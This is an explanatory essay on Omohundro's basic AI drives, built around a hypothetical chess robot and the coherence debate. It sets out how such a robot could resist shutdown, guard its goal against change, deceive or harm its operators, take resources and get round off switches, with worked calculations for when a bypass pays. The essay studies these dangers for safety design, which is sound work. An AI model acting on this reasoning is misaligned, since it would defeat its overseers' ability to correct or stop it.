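# Omohundro's basic AI drives: the AI as an implicit adversary, and his proposals to harden infrastructure

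## Omohundro, the chess robot and the ideas the argument uses

In the conference paper *The Basic AI Drives*, the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) described a robot built only to play chess. He argued that it would be dangerous unless it was designed very carefully. It would resist being turned off, break into other computers to copy itself onto them, and take resources that belong to other people. Omohundro argued that this behavior would follow from the chess goal itself, without anyone programming it in, and that almost any other goal would have similar effects in a sufficiently capable machine. He called these tendencies the basic AI drives. Much of his later work is about how to limit machines that have these drives and protect everything else from them.

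Omohundro uses the chess robot, with small changes, in most of his writing on the subject. In an excerpt from a later paper, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the robot's only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. When people worry about safety, roboticists tend to answer that they can always unplug the robot. But an unplugged robot wins no games, so it would try to prevent the unplugging, and if a roboticist kept trying, it would try to permanently stop that person. More computing power would improve its play, as would money for chess books and tutors, so it would have a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It would also resist a programmer who tried to add checkers to its goal, because it would then play less chess.

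Omohundro later reduced this argument to one conditional in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016): if a machine's goal is to play good chess, and it can't play when it is off, then it should try to stay on. He reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble explaining this to friends. Some people at his lectures had reacted to the argument by standing up, red in the face, and screaming at him.

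### Omohundro and his papers

Omohundro, born in 1959, took degrees in physics and mathematics at Stanford and a doctorate in physics at Berkeley. At Thinking Machines, a maker of parallel computers, he designed the programming language StarLisp. He also wrote the 3D graphics for the mathematics program Mathematica, taught computer science at the University of Illinois and did research at the NEC Research Institute. These details come from the biography on his website, *Innovative Ideas for a Better World*, where he also counts the discovery of the basic AI drives among his achievements. By 2007 he was running Self-Aware Systems, a Palo Alto company that was trying to build the kind of machine he was warning about, an AI able to understand and change its own program. Later he worked as a research scientist at Meta, and he now heads Beneficial AI Research, which he founded.

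Omohundro presented the argument on 9 September 2007 at the Singularity Summit, a meeting in San Francisco on the future of AI. About 1,000 people attended, according to his note *The Singularity Summit 2007*. He was already using a chess program as his example. The program's writer has no thought of self-preservation, he told the audience, "and the damn thing is trying to protect itself from being shut off!" (Omohundro 2007, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*). The paper behind the talk, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), starts from the question of whether anyone can be sure that a system will behave as its designers intended after it has rewritten itself many times.

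In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro tried to make the case as directly as possible. He had a version on his website by the end of November 2007 (Omohundro, 2007). The published text (Omohundro, 2008) fills ten pages in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can take on any intellectual task, as people can. The conference met at the University of Memphis from 1 to 3 March 2008, and Omohundro had ten minutes on the last day. Ron Arkin, who had spoken there about the ethics of military robots, had ended by suggesting that some listeners might wish he were discussing chess machines. Omohundro replied that, unfortunately, even chess robots could do harm, according to *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript he put online a year later (Omohundro, 2009).

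The 2012 book chapter *Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good* extended the analysis to machines with limited computing power. It also proposed the "Safe-AI Scaffolding" strategy, a plan for building safe systems in stages, according to the abstract on the Self-Aware Systems site. That December, Omohundro gave a keynote at an Oxford conference on the risks of AGI, which he announced in *Oxford keynote on Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2012). His article *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, which shares the talk's title, went online as a preprint in February 2013 and appeared in 2014 in a special issue of the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*. The philosopher Vincent Müller wrote the issue's editorial, *Risks of general artificial intelligence* (2014).

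In *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, Omohundro (2013) argued that the computing infrastructure of the day would be vulnerable to unconstrained systems with these drives. He proposed using mathematical proof to build safe, limited systems, and discussed how to stop harmful ones. Readers downloaded the article 10,000 times in its first week, according to Self-Aware Systems' *Positive Intelligent Technologies*. The publisher's press release about chess robots and Judgment Day may have helped. In *Autonomous Systems Paper and Media Interest* (2014), Omohundro linked to seventeen articles covering the paper and observed that most dwelt on the dangers, while some also discussed his approaches to safe development.

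Omohundro wrote his best-known later paper on the remedies with the MIT physicist Max Tegmark. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) traces its approach in part to the 2013 preprint and extends it to physical devices such as drones and DNA synthesis machines. Omohundro has continued this work, and his talk for the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars, *Provable AI Safety* (2026), went online in February 2026.

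These papers address two questions. The first is whether people must treat a system with an innocent goal as an opponent of its own safety mechanisms, which are the off switches, access restrictions and other devices put in or around it to limit harm. The second is whether engineers can make the machines that society depends on withstand such an opponent. In *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (2013), Omohundro wrote that future computing infrastructure must protect against harmful autonomous systems. He describes the opponent in terms borrowed from economics and draws on computer security and logic for the defence.

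### Utility, instrumental goals and drives

Omohundro based his model of a goal-seeking machine on the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded in the 1940s. The theory's central idea is the *utility function*, a rule that assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the system prefers. A commuter who cares only about getting home quickly could use minus the number of minutes on the road, so a 30-minute trip (−30) scores higher than a 45-minute trip (−45). For a chess program, Omohundro suggested using the total number of games it wins in a given future.

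Outcomes are seldom certain, so the system also needs beliefs about how likely each one is. The *expected utility* of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Here $a$ is the action, $o$ is a possible outcome, $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability the system assigns to that outcome if it takes the action, and $U(o)$ is the outcome's utility. Omohundro's example in the 2007 talk was the choice between two Californian freeways, the 101 and the 280. Suppose, with invented figures, that the 101 takes 30 minutes on six days out of ten and 70 minutes on the other four, while the 280 always takes 45. If utility is minus the travel time in minutes, the expected utility of the 101 is 0.6 × (−30) + 0.4 × (−70) = −46, and that of the 280 is −45, so the commuter should take the 280, although the 101 is faster on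 most days.

Another driver on the same roads must arrive within 40 minutes to catch a plane. Catching it is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0. The 101 scores 0.6 and the 280 scores 0, so this driver takes the 101 instead, although the traffic is the same. Omohundro stressed this separation between what a system prefers and what it believes. A traffic report changes the driver's probabilities but not the utilities.

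A rational system, in the economic sense, takes the action with the highest expected utility. Omohundro writes that machines "want" things or "feel" a pressure, and these verbs can be read as shorthand for the result of that calculation.

An *instrumental goal*, which Omohundro usually calls a "subgoal", is something that a system pursues because it helps to reach another goal, not for its own sake. For example, someone driving to Los Angeles buys petrol in order to get there. Similarly, the chess robot seeks money to pay for books and tutors.

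Omohundro uses the word *drives* for instrumental goals that are useful for so many purposes that they appear in systems with quite different final goals. A bakery and a garage sell different things, but both owners look for cheaper electricity. Either owner can choose a more expensive supplier, perhaps to support a local wind farm, and pay the difference. Similarly, Omohundro said in the 2007 talk that a system need not follow the drives if its top-level goals contradict them, but that not following them has an economic cost. The abstract of the 2008 paper defines drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

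So a drive is a default tendency, which designers can outweigh by giving a system other goals. The word doesn't imply feeling, since a chess program can block its own shutdown without fearing death. Omohundro chose the term because AI systems, like humans and animals, act on their drives only as long as nothing overrides them.

His list of drives has varied. In 2007 he listed four: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. In the abstract of the 2012 chapter he named self-protection, resource acquisition, replication, goal preservation, efficiency and self-improvement. Every version includes self-protection, resource acquisition and efficiency.

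### Adversary models, specifications and proofs

People who design defences start with an *adversary model*, a description of what the attacker they expect wants, can do, knows and has access to. Someone buying a bicycle lock makes a rough one, since a lock that stops a passer-by with pliers and two minutes to spare may not stop a thief with a power saw and the whole night. For AI, Tegmark and Omohundro follow the engineer Nancy Leveson, who wrote the textbook *Engineering a Safer World*, in modelling the adversary's capabilities together with the possible harm and the surrounding system that makes the harm possible. They treat the abilities of existing AI systems as a lower bound on those of a future attacker, and they expect every AGI to hack computers at least as well as today's best human hackers.

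A *specification* is a precise, machine-readable statement of what a program or device must or must not do. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a lock that opens if and only if someone uses the correct key. The condition needs both parts, because a lock welded shut would satisfy "only if" alone, and a lock that opens for everyone would satisfy "if" alone.

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a model of a program or device meets its specification. For example, a ticket machine must return the money inserted minus the fare. A tester who buys a thousand tickets and counts the change each time learns only about those thousand purchases. A proof works from the text of the program and covers every combination of coins and fares that the model allows. The proof applies only to the model, so it doesn't cover a jammed coin tube unless the model includes jams.

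Engineers have verified real software in this way. Tegmark and Omohundro cite seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system). People wrote both its code and its proofs, with what Tegmark and Omohundro call "gargantuan effort". They also describe Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer supplies the code and the specification, and Dafny tries to prove automatically that the code meets the specification. If it fails, the programmer can add hints, such as a condition that stays true on every pass through a loop.

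The last term is the *proof checker*, a small program that checks each step of a proof, whoever or whatever produced it. Checking a proof can be much easier than finding one, as it is with Sudoku. A hard puzzle may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid in a minute or two by looking for repeated digits in the rows, columns and boxes and comparing the grid with the printed clues. They don't need to know how the solver found the answer, or to trust the solver. Tegmark says in *Provably Safe AI*, a talk on computer-generated code that comes with proofs, that the checking program is 300 lines of Python, however complex the proof.

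## How a harmless goal produces the drives

Omohundro first tries to show that a machine able to improve itself will come to maximize expected utility, whatever design its builders started with. He then derives the drives by working out what such a machine would do to pursue almost any goal. Critics have mostly attacked the first part of the argument, but the second depends on it less than he supposed.

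### From self-improvement to expected utility

Von Neumann, Morgenstern and the economists who extended their theory began with axioms that they thought any rational agent had to accept. Omohundro considered this a weak starting point for AI, since a system that evolved in some complicated way need not obey them. In the 2007 talk he asked instead what a system loses by breaking them. He called a situation a *vulnerability* if the system uses up resources and gets nothing it values in return. These resources are physical, namely space, time, matter and free energy, which is energy that can do useful work.

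The simplest vulnerability is a circular preference. In the 2008 talk, Omohundro imagined someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Starting in Memphis, this person drives to Chicago, then to New York, then back to Memphis. The driver prefers each city to the one before, but ends up back at the start, having used up petrol and time. No utility function fits these preferences, because Memphis would need a higher utility than itself.

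Other agents can profit from this. A taxi firm that charges $50 a leg earns $150 each time the traveler completes the loop. Inconsistent beliefs can also lose an agent money. Suppose an agent assigns a 60% probability to rain tomorrow and a 60% probability to a dry day. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. It spends $1.20 and collects $1 whatever the weather. Omohundro calls such offers "Dutch bets", but the more common name is a Dutch book.

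Competition and natural selection remove faults of this kind only if they currently do harm. In 2007 Omohundro described a bird that saw its reflection in the shiny bumper of his family's car, took it for a rival and flew at it for hours, returning every day for a month. Its ancestors had never encountered bumpers, so evolution had not corrected the mistake. A self-improving system, he argued, would search its own program for every possible vulnerability, including those that nobody had exploited yet, and would remove them unless the repair would take too many resources. He concluded that a system with no vulnerabilities left must behave as a rational economic agent, so neural networks, theorem provers and evolved programs would all converge on the same behavior.

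Designers push in this direction too. In the 2013 preprint, Omohundro used the example of Israel's Iron Dome missile defense, whose control system has to choose which incoming missiles to intercept. Each interception takes two interceptors at $50,000 apiece, while the attacker's missile may have cost a few hundred dollars and be heading for an empty field. Suppose, with invented figures, that a missile has a 1 in 200 chance of doing $10 million of damage. The expected damage is $50,000, less than the $100,000 cost of intercepting it, so the system should let it fall. If the chance is 1 in 20, the expected damage is $500,000, and firing is worth the money if the interception works more than one time in five. A system that valued the same damage differently from one minute to the next would waste interceptors or let the wrong missiles through, so its designers want it to value damage on one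 consistent scale.

The missile example is easier to accept because it doesn't depend on a machine that rewrites itself. But it also supports a narrower conclusion, since engineers who want consistent choices between missiles don't need to build something that plans for its own future.

### The formula for rational action and its cost

The 2013 preprint contains a formula for what a fully rational system would do. Time runs in steps from 1 to $N$. At each step $t$ the system receives a sensory input $S_t$ and takes an action $A_t$. The utility function $U$ scores a whole sequence of inputs, and $P$ is the probability the system assigns to that sequence, given its actions. Write $h$ for the inputs received so far, $f$ for a possible sequence of future inputs, $b$ for the actions already taken, $a$ for an action the system could take now and $r$ for the rational actions it will take later.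 In this shorter notation, Omohundro's rational action is

$$A_t^R = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{f} U(h, f)\; P(h, f \mid b, a, r)$$

This is the freeway calculation again, except that the system considers every sequence of inputs that might follow, up to step $N$, and assumes that it will also act rationally later. The calculation includes learning, because the inputs received so far change the probabilities of later ones.

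The straightforward calculation takes on the order of $N S^N A^N$ steps, where $S$ is now the number of possible inputs and $A$ the number of possible actions. With ten of each and ten time steps, that is $10 \times 10^{10} \times 10^{10} = 10^{21}$. A computer that performs a billion steps a second would need more than 30,000 years to choose the machine's first action. Adding an eleventh time step makes the calculation 110 times longer.

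So no real machine can follow the formula, as Omohundro acknowledged. He instead described "rationally shaped" systems, which approximate the rational action as well as their computing resources allow. As those resources grow, the best design moves from fixed responses, like a thermostat's, through learning, memory and deliberation to self-improvement and finally full rationality. Omohundro wrote that sufficiently powerful systems still have all the problematic drives, and that weaker ones would be driven to gain resources until they could act on those drives.

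His claim about weaker systems looks doubtful for the simplest ones. A thermostat doesn't compare possible futures, so nothing in it favors getting a faster processor. Pressure to gain resources can begin only when a system's calculations, or those of whoever is shaping it, account for how more resources would affect its later performance.

### The dispute over coherence

Researchers call an agent *coherent* if it has no vulnerabilities of the kind Omohundro described, and they call arguments like his *coherence arguments*. AI safety researchers often use these arguments to argue that advanced systems will also be *goal-directed*, or in Katja Grace's words, "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely".

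Rohin Shah rejected that inference in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. As AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* summarizes it, he argued that any behavior is consistent with coherence, because someone can always write down a utility function that rates the system's actual history above every other. For example, a robot that spins in place until its battery runs out perfectly maximizes a utility function that rates doing so highest. If coherence rules out no behavior, it can't by itself show that a system will steer the world toward any outcome.

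The objection also applies to the Memphis driver. If the driver values the round trip itself, the petrol isn't wasted. Omohundro counts it as a loss because he assumes the driver's preferences are about which city to be in.

Among the replies, *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* accepts the argument as technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behavior. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argued that coherence arguments may discourage behavior that they don't rule out. This seems right for systems that already have some aims in the world. A delivery robot with conflicting aims does worse by its own standards, so it has a reason to resolve the conflict, even though no theorem rules out a robot that prefers to remain incoherent.

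Another way to meet Shah's point is to restrict what the utility function can be about. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) assumes a world in which each state and action fully determine the next state, and only the state at some final time has value. The trick with histories no longer works there. A system that steers to outcome X when Y was available, and on another occasion steers to Y when X was available, can't be maximizing any utility function that ranks one above the other. A function that ranks them equally still fits, so even here some aims have to come from outside the theorem. The restriction restores Omohundro's conclusion, but the conclusion then depends heavily on the restriction, because assuming that a system cares about how the world ends up already assumes a good part of goal-directedness.

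In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley found that none of the results people usually cite proves that an agent must either maximize expected utility or risk choosing something worse by its own standards. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, for instance, proves that an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, but it doesn't show that an agent that violates them can be exploited. Thornley thinks the mistaken claim goes back to Omohundro's 2007 paper, which tried to derive the theorem from a lack of vulnerabilities and, on his reading, overlooked two of the axioms, Completeness and Continuity.

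Completeness is the more important omission. It requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent. Thornley's counterexample is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone may have no preference between them. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it, as it would with one of two equal piles of cash. If the extra dollar doesn't do this, they have what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*, which can't be represented by assigning one number to each option.

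A trader might try to exploit the gap. He offers the album in exchange for the egg, and the agent, having no preference, accepts. Then he offers the egg back minus a dollar, and the agent accepts again, leaving it with something strictly worse than what it started with. But the agent's preferences don't force it to make both trades. It can avoid the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg, it would then refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album. Thornley proves that this policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it can reason backward from the last offer to the first. He adds that the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book gives an exploitation argument for each of the four axioms, but assumes Completeness in the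 arguments for the other three.

Circular preferences among Memphis, Chicago and New York are still a fault in a driver who cares about which city they are in. But an agent can remove all its circular preferences and still have gaps in its preferences, so removing vulnerabilities need not produce a utility function.

Gaps in an agent's preferences could matter for off switches. Suppose an agent prefers a better plan to a worse one, and has no preference between the worse plan and being shut down. If its preferences are complete, it must be indifferent between the worse plan and shutdown, so it must prefer the better plan to shutdown. Thornley makes this point in a forum comment under the name EJT. An agent with gaps can lack a preference between shutdown and either plan. In a journal article on ensuring that powerful agents can be turned off, Thornley says he expects the solution to include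 conditions on agents' preferences. This doesn't settle whether engineers can train such gaps into a capable system, or whether the gaps would last.

The drives require much less than full expected-utility maximization. Omohundro's one-sentence version needs only a machine that ranks futures with more good chess above futures with less, can foresee that being off means less chess, and acts accordingly. An agent could do this even with many gaps in its preferences about other things, such as eggs and albums. The critics have undermined a different claim, that almost every powerful system will end up like this whatever it was at the start.

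### Does a chess program have goals outside chess?

The derivation of the drives also assumes that the robot can consider actions other than chess moves. The Utrecht researcher Jan Broersen objected to this assumption in Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*. Programmers give a chess program a *search space*, the set of positions and moves it looks through, and the program's goal has meaning only inside that space. More computing power lets the program look further ahead in the game, but not consider a bank robbery, since no sequence of chess moves is a bank robbery. Broersen also doubts that programs have goals, though he grants for the sake of argument that it can be useful to talk as if they did.

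He anticipated the reply that someone might give the program a search space that includes actions in the world, but he thought this begged the question. He wrote that people who teach chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants shouldn't be surprised when it kills its opponent.

Broersen is right that ordinary chess programs will never defend their plugs, and right to reject any reading of Omohundro on which they would. But Omohundro had defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal "by taking actions in the world", and his example is a robot that knows about sockets, money and people. In his reply about the drone, Broersen accepts the conclusion for machines of that kind. His reply also shows that the argument requires the machine's model of the world to include the machine itself, the switch and the people who might use it, and some of the machine's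 available actions to affect them. How many real systems meet these conditions depends on what people build. An agent that can write and run commands on the computer hosting it comes much closer than a chess program does.

### Self-protection

Take a chess robot that does meet the condition, and let its utility be the number of games it will ever win. Let $V$ be the number of further wins it expects if it stays on. Some action would lower the probability of a shutdown by $q$, at a cost of $c$ wins, because the robot has to stop playing in order to do it. The action raises expected utility whenever

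$$qV > c$$

Suppose the robot expects 5,000 more wins and estimates a 20% chance that someone will unplug it tomorrow. Guarding the socket would remove that risk but take the time it needs for ten wins. The robot would gain $0.2 \times 5{,}000 = 1{,}000$ expected wins and lose 10.

In the 2007 talk, Omohundro made the stronger claim that an outcome in which the agent dies has the lowest possible utility. That doesn't follow from a goal like this one. A robot unplugged after 3,000 wins still has those wins, and it would risk shutdown for enough extra games. The inequality gives the same drive without the exaggeration, and it also shows when the drive is weak.

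The system could also lose future wins through damage, theft or intrusion, so Omohundro argues that it would protect itself against these as well as against being unplugged. It would strengthen its hardware, store its data in several places with error detection, and learn to recognize deception. He also considers how a weak system could hold out against a strong one. In his "energy encryption", the weak system scrambles its stored energy so that no other system can use it, and throws away the key if attacked. The stronger system then gains more by trading than by conquest.

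### Goal protection and its exceptions

An agent judges a proposed change to its goal by its present utility function, the only standard it has. Suppose the roboticist wants the chess robot to spend half its time on checkers. After the change, the robot would go on to win about 2,500 games of chess instead of 5,000. It would also win many games of checkers and would then be content with them. But the present robot gives checkers no value, so it scores the plan at 2,500 and resists. In Omohundro's more extreme example, a malicious arsonist talks an agent that loves books into wanting to burn them, and its future self would then work against what it now wants.

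This whole argument depends on the agent judging the future by its current goal. A system that judged each future by whatever goal it would have at the time might prefer to switch to an easier one. Omohundro's systems use their current goal because he defines their utility over what happens in the world.

The same distinction determines whether an agent would falsify its own score. Researchers call this *wireheading*, after rats that pressed a lever to stimulate the pleasure centers of their brains and lost interest in food. A chess robot presumably has a memory register that counts its wins. If its goal is to maximize that number, it can stop playing and raise the number directly. A false count is useless to a robot whose goal is to win games, so it has a reason to protect the register from corruption. Omohundro therefore thought the danger depends on exactly how the designers formulate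 the goal. They may well formulate it badly, since a register is much easier to specify in a program than a game won in the outside world.

Omohundro admitted three exceptions to goal protection, all of which arise because a utility function is physically stored in the machine. One exception is a goal that refers to itself. If an agent's utility is the length of time for which its stored utility function has the value zero, it does best by rewriting that function. He called this case very obscure and doubted that anyone would want to design such a system.

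An agent whose utility function takes up a lot of memory might also free up space by deleting the parts that deal with situations it never expects to meet. Omohundro considered this unlikely as well, though more plausible in an agent with very few resources than in one with many.

The exception that interested Omohundro most came from Carl Shulman. An agent may gain by committing itself to revenge. Suppose a rival can steal a tenth of its resources, and punishing the thief would use up another fifth. Punishment after the theft would only add to the loss, so a rival who knows the agent's goals can steal safely. If the agent adds a term to its utility function that values retaliation, and lets the rival see it, the threat becomes credible. If the threat works, the rival leaves the resources alone and the agent never has to retaliate, so the change serves its original goal. The rival must be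 able to verify the change, because a bluff would use fewer resources than a real commitment and look the same from outside.

Shulman's case is harder to dismiss than the other two, because capable agents will often deal with others who can threaten them or bargain with them. Omohundro suggests similar cases in the 2013 preprint. A very poor system might accept money to promote a marketer's products, a defeated military system would give up part of its goals rather than be destroyed, and a criminal system might avoid being locked up by agreeing to "rehabilitation" that adds law-abiding terms to its utility function.

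These exceptions follow from the same calculation as the rule. If the chess robot is certain that the roboticist will scrap it unless it takes up checkers, it should take up checkers, because half its future chess is worth more to it than none. So the robot should protect its goal only as long as it has a better option than giving in.

### Resources, efficiency and copies

Omohundro borrowed an old joke that programmers are devices for turning pizza into code, and described a rational system as a device for turning resources into expected utility. Extra resources can't make such a system worse off if it can leave them unused, and for most goals they will help.

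Getting resources takes time, though, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how long the system expects to use them. Suppose the robot can stop playing for three weeks to obtain a second computer, and afterward wins twice as many games per week as before. Over $T$ weeks it gets $2(T-3)$ weeks' worth of ordinary wins instead of $T$, so the pause helps only if $T$ is more than six. A robot with four weeks left should keep playing. One with a thousand years left should look for a great many computers. As Omohundro put it in the talk, "You're building a chess machine, and the damn thing wants to build a spaceship." He explained that most matter and energy is in space, and that the pressure to go there is strongest when the time horizon is very long. He also expected systems to hurry, since resources they get early serve them longer, and others can't take what a system has already taken.

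This alone doesn't determine how the robot would get its computers. Omohundro listed trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder among the ways to obtain what belongs to others. A robot whose only goal is chess has no reason to prefer buying a computer to stealing one, except for the effect on future chess. If theft is likely to end with the police unplugging it, the robot will buy the computer. Its good conduct therefore depends on its being weaker than the people who enforce the rules.

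Efficiency is the mildest of the drives. A better search algorithm costs the robot something once and helps in every game afterward, so it should look for improvements early. It should also divide its resources according to what Omohundro called the *resource balance principle*: at the best division, a little more of a resource must add the same expected utility wherever it goes. If $r_i$ is the amount that part $i$ of the system receives, then

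$$\frac{\partial EU}{\partial r_1} = \frac{\partial EU}{\partial r_2} = \cdots = \frac{\partial EU}{\partial r_n}$$

Suppose one more processor for looking ahead would add three wins a year, while one more for judging positions would add one. Moving a processor from judging to looking ahead would then add a net two wins a year, and the robot should keep moving processors until an extra one would add as many wins in either task. In the 2007 talk, Omohundro applied the same principle to the sizes of the heart and lungs and to memory. A system should keep a detailed memory of a tiger, because that memory could one day save the system, and compress or forget experiences that will never matter again.

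The drive to replicate depends on whose wins the utility function counts. If it counts games won by any copy of the program, a thousand copies can win about a thousand times as many games, so the robot should copy itself as widely as it can. If it counts only games won by the original machine, copies are useful mainly as helpers and bodyguards. Copies also make the loss of any one of them less serious, which weakens self-protection. Omohundro still expected each copy to protect itself, because it can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of any other copy's. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes a case where that reason fails, in which two AIs have the same goals and the less capable one may decide to destroy itself and leave everything to the stronger.

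### Self-improvement

Self-improvement takes efficiency further, to a complete redesign of the system. In the 2008 talk, Omohundro argued that a change to a system's own program affects everything it does afterward, so the benefits of a better learning method are permanent, and so is the damage from a mistake that alters the goal. A system should therefore study itself closely before it changes anything. It should also write its goal down clearly, because its builders may have left the goal implicit in an algorithm, where a later version could misread or lose it. Omohundro concluded that even a system without an explicit utility function has a reason to give itself one.

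The argument is circular, since self-improvement was supposed to make systems rational, and now rationality makes them want to improve themselves. This isn't a problem if a system starts with some goal and some ability to foresee the effects of changing itself, as Omohundro assumed. But a system without those two things has no way to start the process. And if Thornley is right about preferential gaps, a system that writes down its goals may find that its ranking of outcomes is incomplete and that it has no reason to complete it.

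### Goals with limits

The chess robot's goal is to win as many games as possible, forever, but most tasks people give machines aren't so open-ended. Omohundro considered goals with built-in limits on resource use and thought that systems with such goals would still face pressure to expand. How far he is right depends on the kind of limit.

A time limit mostly weakens the drives that work like investments. If only games won tonight count, the robot has no use for a spaceship, or for a second computer that takes three weeks to get. The robot still protects itself, but $V$ is now only the wins remaining tonight, so it falls to zero at midnight. After that, the robot has no reason to stop anyone from unplugging it.

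A goal limited to a fixed amount can still produce the drives. Suppose the robot's goal is to win one game this evening, with a utility of 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. It has a 95% chance of winning if it can finish, and a 1% chance that someone unplugs it first. Guarding the plug raises its expected utility from $0.99 \times 0.95 = 0.9405$ to $0.95$. The gain is less than one hundredth, but the goal includes no penalty for guarding the plug, so the robot still guards it. Even after winning, it might keep checking that the game really counted, as long as it has any doubt and no more useful action to take.

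The result changes if the utility function includes a penalty for getting in someone's way. With a penalty of 0.02, guarding the plug loses more than the 0.0095 it gains, so the robot leaves the plug alone. A more extreme case is the goal of using as few resources as possible, which LessWrong Wiki gives as an exception to the drives. Omohundro also mentioned the goal of turning oneself off, which he classed with the "perverse" goals that don't matter for most real systems. A modest penalty is more practical than either goal, but it has to be larger than anything the robot could gain by interfering. A penalty of 0.02 that is ample for one evening's game would not restrain a robot with 5,000 wins at stake.

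## Why a safety mechanism becomes an obstacle

Designers can put a barrier around a machine instead of changing its goal. In the 2008 talk, Omohundro considered an operating system that denies a program access to its own machine code, so that the program can't rewrite itself. He expected this to fail if the system was intelligent and rewriting itself would serve its goals, because "it will treat any barriers as problems to solve, something to work around." For a chess robot, a locked file and an opponent's well-placed bishop are both obstacles to winning more games, and its goal gives it no reason to treat the lock differently.

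Omohundro then imagined designers putting the barrier inside the machine, by giving the system a revulsion to changing its source code, something like nausea. He thought a capable system would get around this too. It could build a separate agent to do the computations it can't do itself. Or it could write an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and improve what the interpreter runs without changing its own source code. He thought it hopeless to block such routes one at a time, and in 2013 he again warned that systems would be motivated to break their constraints.

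Both barriers fail because they rule out particular actions, while other actions can still reach the outcome the goal rewards. A stronger aversion than the one Omohundro described would make the system give a low value to any future containing an improved version of itself, whoever built it. The system would then gain nothing from the separate agent or the interpreter. But it is hard to define "improved version" without also ruling out every useful program the system might write.

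Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, objected on similar grounds to adding a penalty for deception to a machine's goal. If the machine still gains by misleading its programmers, the penalty gives it a reason to search for ways of influencing them that the definition of deception doesn't cover. They compared this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread. In their view, designers shouldn't build a machine that runs such a search, even if they expect the search to fail.

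Another weakness of an off switch is that it needs a person to press it. Even if the chess robot guards its socket, the roboticist can still cut the cable or come back with help, so the robot ends up trying to stop the roboticist permanently. Omohundro pointed out that nothing in its utility function gives murder a negative weight. Deceiving the roboticist or persuading them that all is well would serve the same purpose. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, described the same problem with a person sitting in a room, finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. The AI then has to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, which Armstrong thought would be only slightly harder for a superintelligent AI.

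### The adversary model behind the argument

Omohundro's argument contains the parts of an adversary model, though he didn't lay one out. The table compares the chess robot with a more familiar attacker, a gang that encrypts companies' files and demands a ransom.

| | Ransomware gang | Chess robot |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Money, from any victim who will pay | More wins, with the safety mechanism in the way |
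| Capability | Whatever skills and tools it can learn, hire or buy | Whatever its designers gave it for the task, plus its own improvements |
| Knowledge | Mostly what it can find out from outside | Possibly its own code, its hardware and its operators' routines |
| Access | It has to break in | It starts inside, with permissions it needs for its work |
| Persistence | Until an easier victim turns up or arrest looks likely | As long as the mechanism lowers its expected wins |

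The robot has no malice, so its operators can't screen for hostile intent. If they inspected its goal, they would find only chess. Its designers also supply the abilities it would use against them. Planning further ahead helps the robot win more games, but it also helps it find more ways around its off switch. Withholding this skill would make the robot worse at chess.

Ordinary security often works by sending the attacker elsewhere. A thief who can't break a bicycle's lock can take another bicycle, but the robot gains nothing by disabling another machine's switch. In this respect, the robot is more like a dishonest employee than a burglar, because it already has access and has a specific target.

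The defenders have some unusual advantages, though. They choose the attacker's objective, and they can read its code and test copies of it before giving it any power. The robot also has no reason to spend time on a safety mechanism that doesn't reduce its expected wins.

### When a bypass is worth trying

Even a mechanism that reduces the robot's expected wins may not be worth attacking. In an invented example, not Omohundro's own, a robot would win $V = 100$ more games if it ran undisturbed, but there is a probability $q = 0.3$ that its operators will shut it down before it wins any of them. Bypassing the off switch would take time worth $c = 5$ games and would succeed with probability $p$. If the attempt fails, the operators scrap the robot and it wins nothing more.

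If the robot leaves the switch alone, it expects $0.7 \times 100 = 70$ wins. If it tries the bypass, it expects $95p$. So it tries only if $p(V - c) > (1 - q)V$, or

$$p > \frac{(1-q)V}{V-c} = \frac{70}{95} \approx 0.74$$

When the bypass is certain to work, this reduces to the condition for self-protection in the previous section, $qV > c$.

Hardening the switch means lowering $p$ or raising $c$. If the robot can defeat the switch only half the time, trying gives it 47.5 expected wins, so it leaves the switch alone and takes the 70. If the bypass takes as long as 20 games instead of 5, the robot gains from trying only if its success rate is above 0.875. At 30 games, it gains nothing even if the bypass always works.

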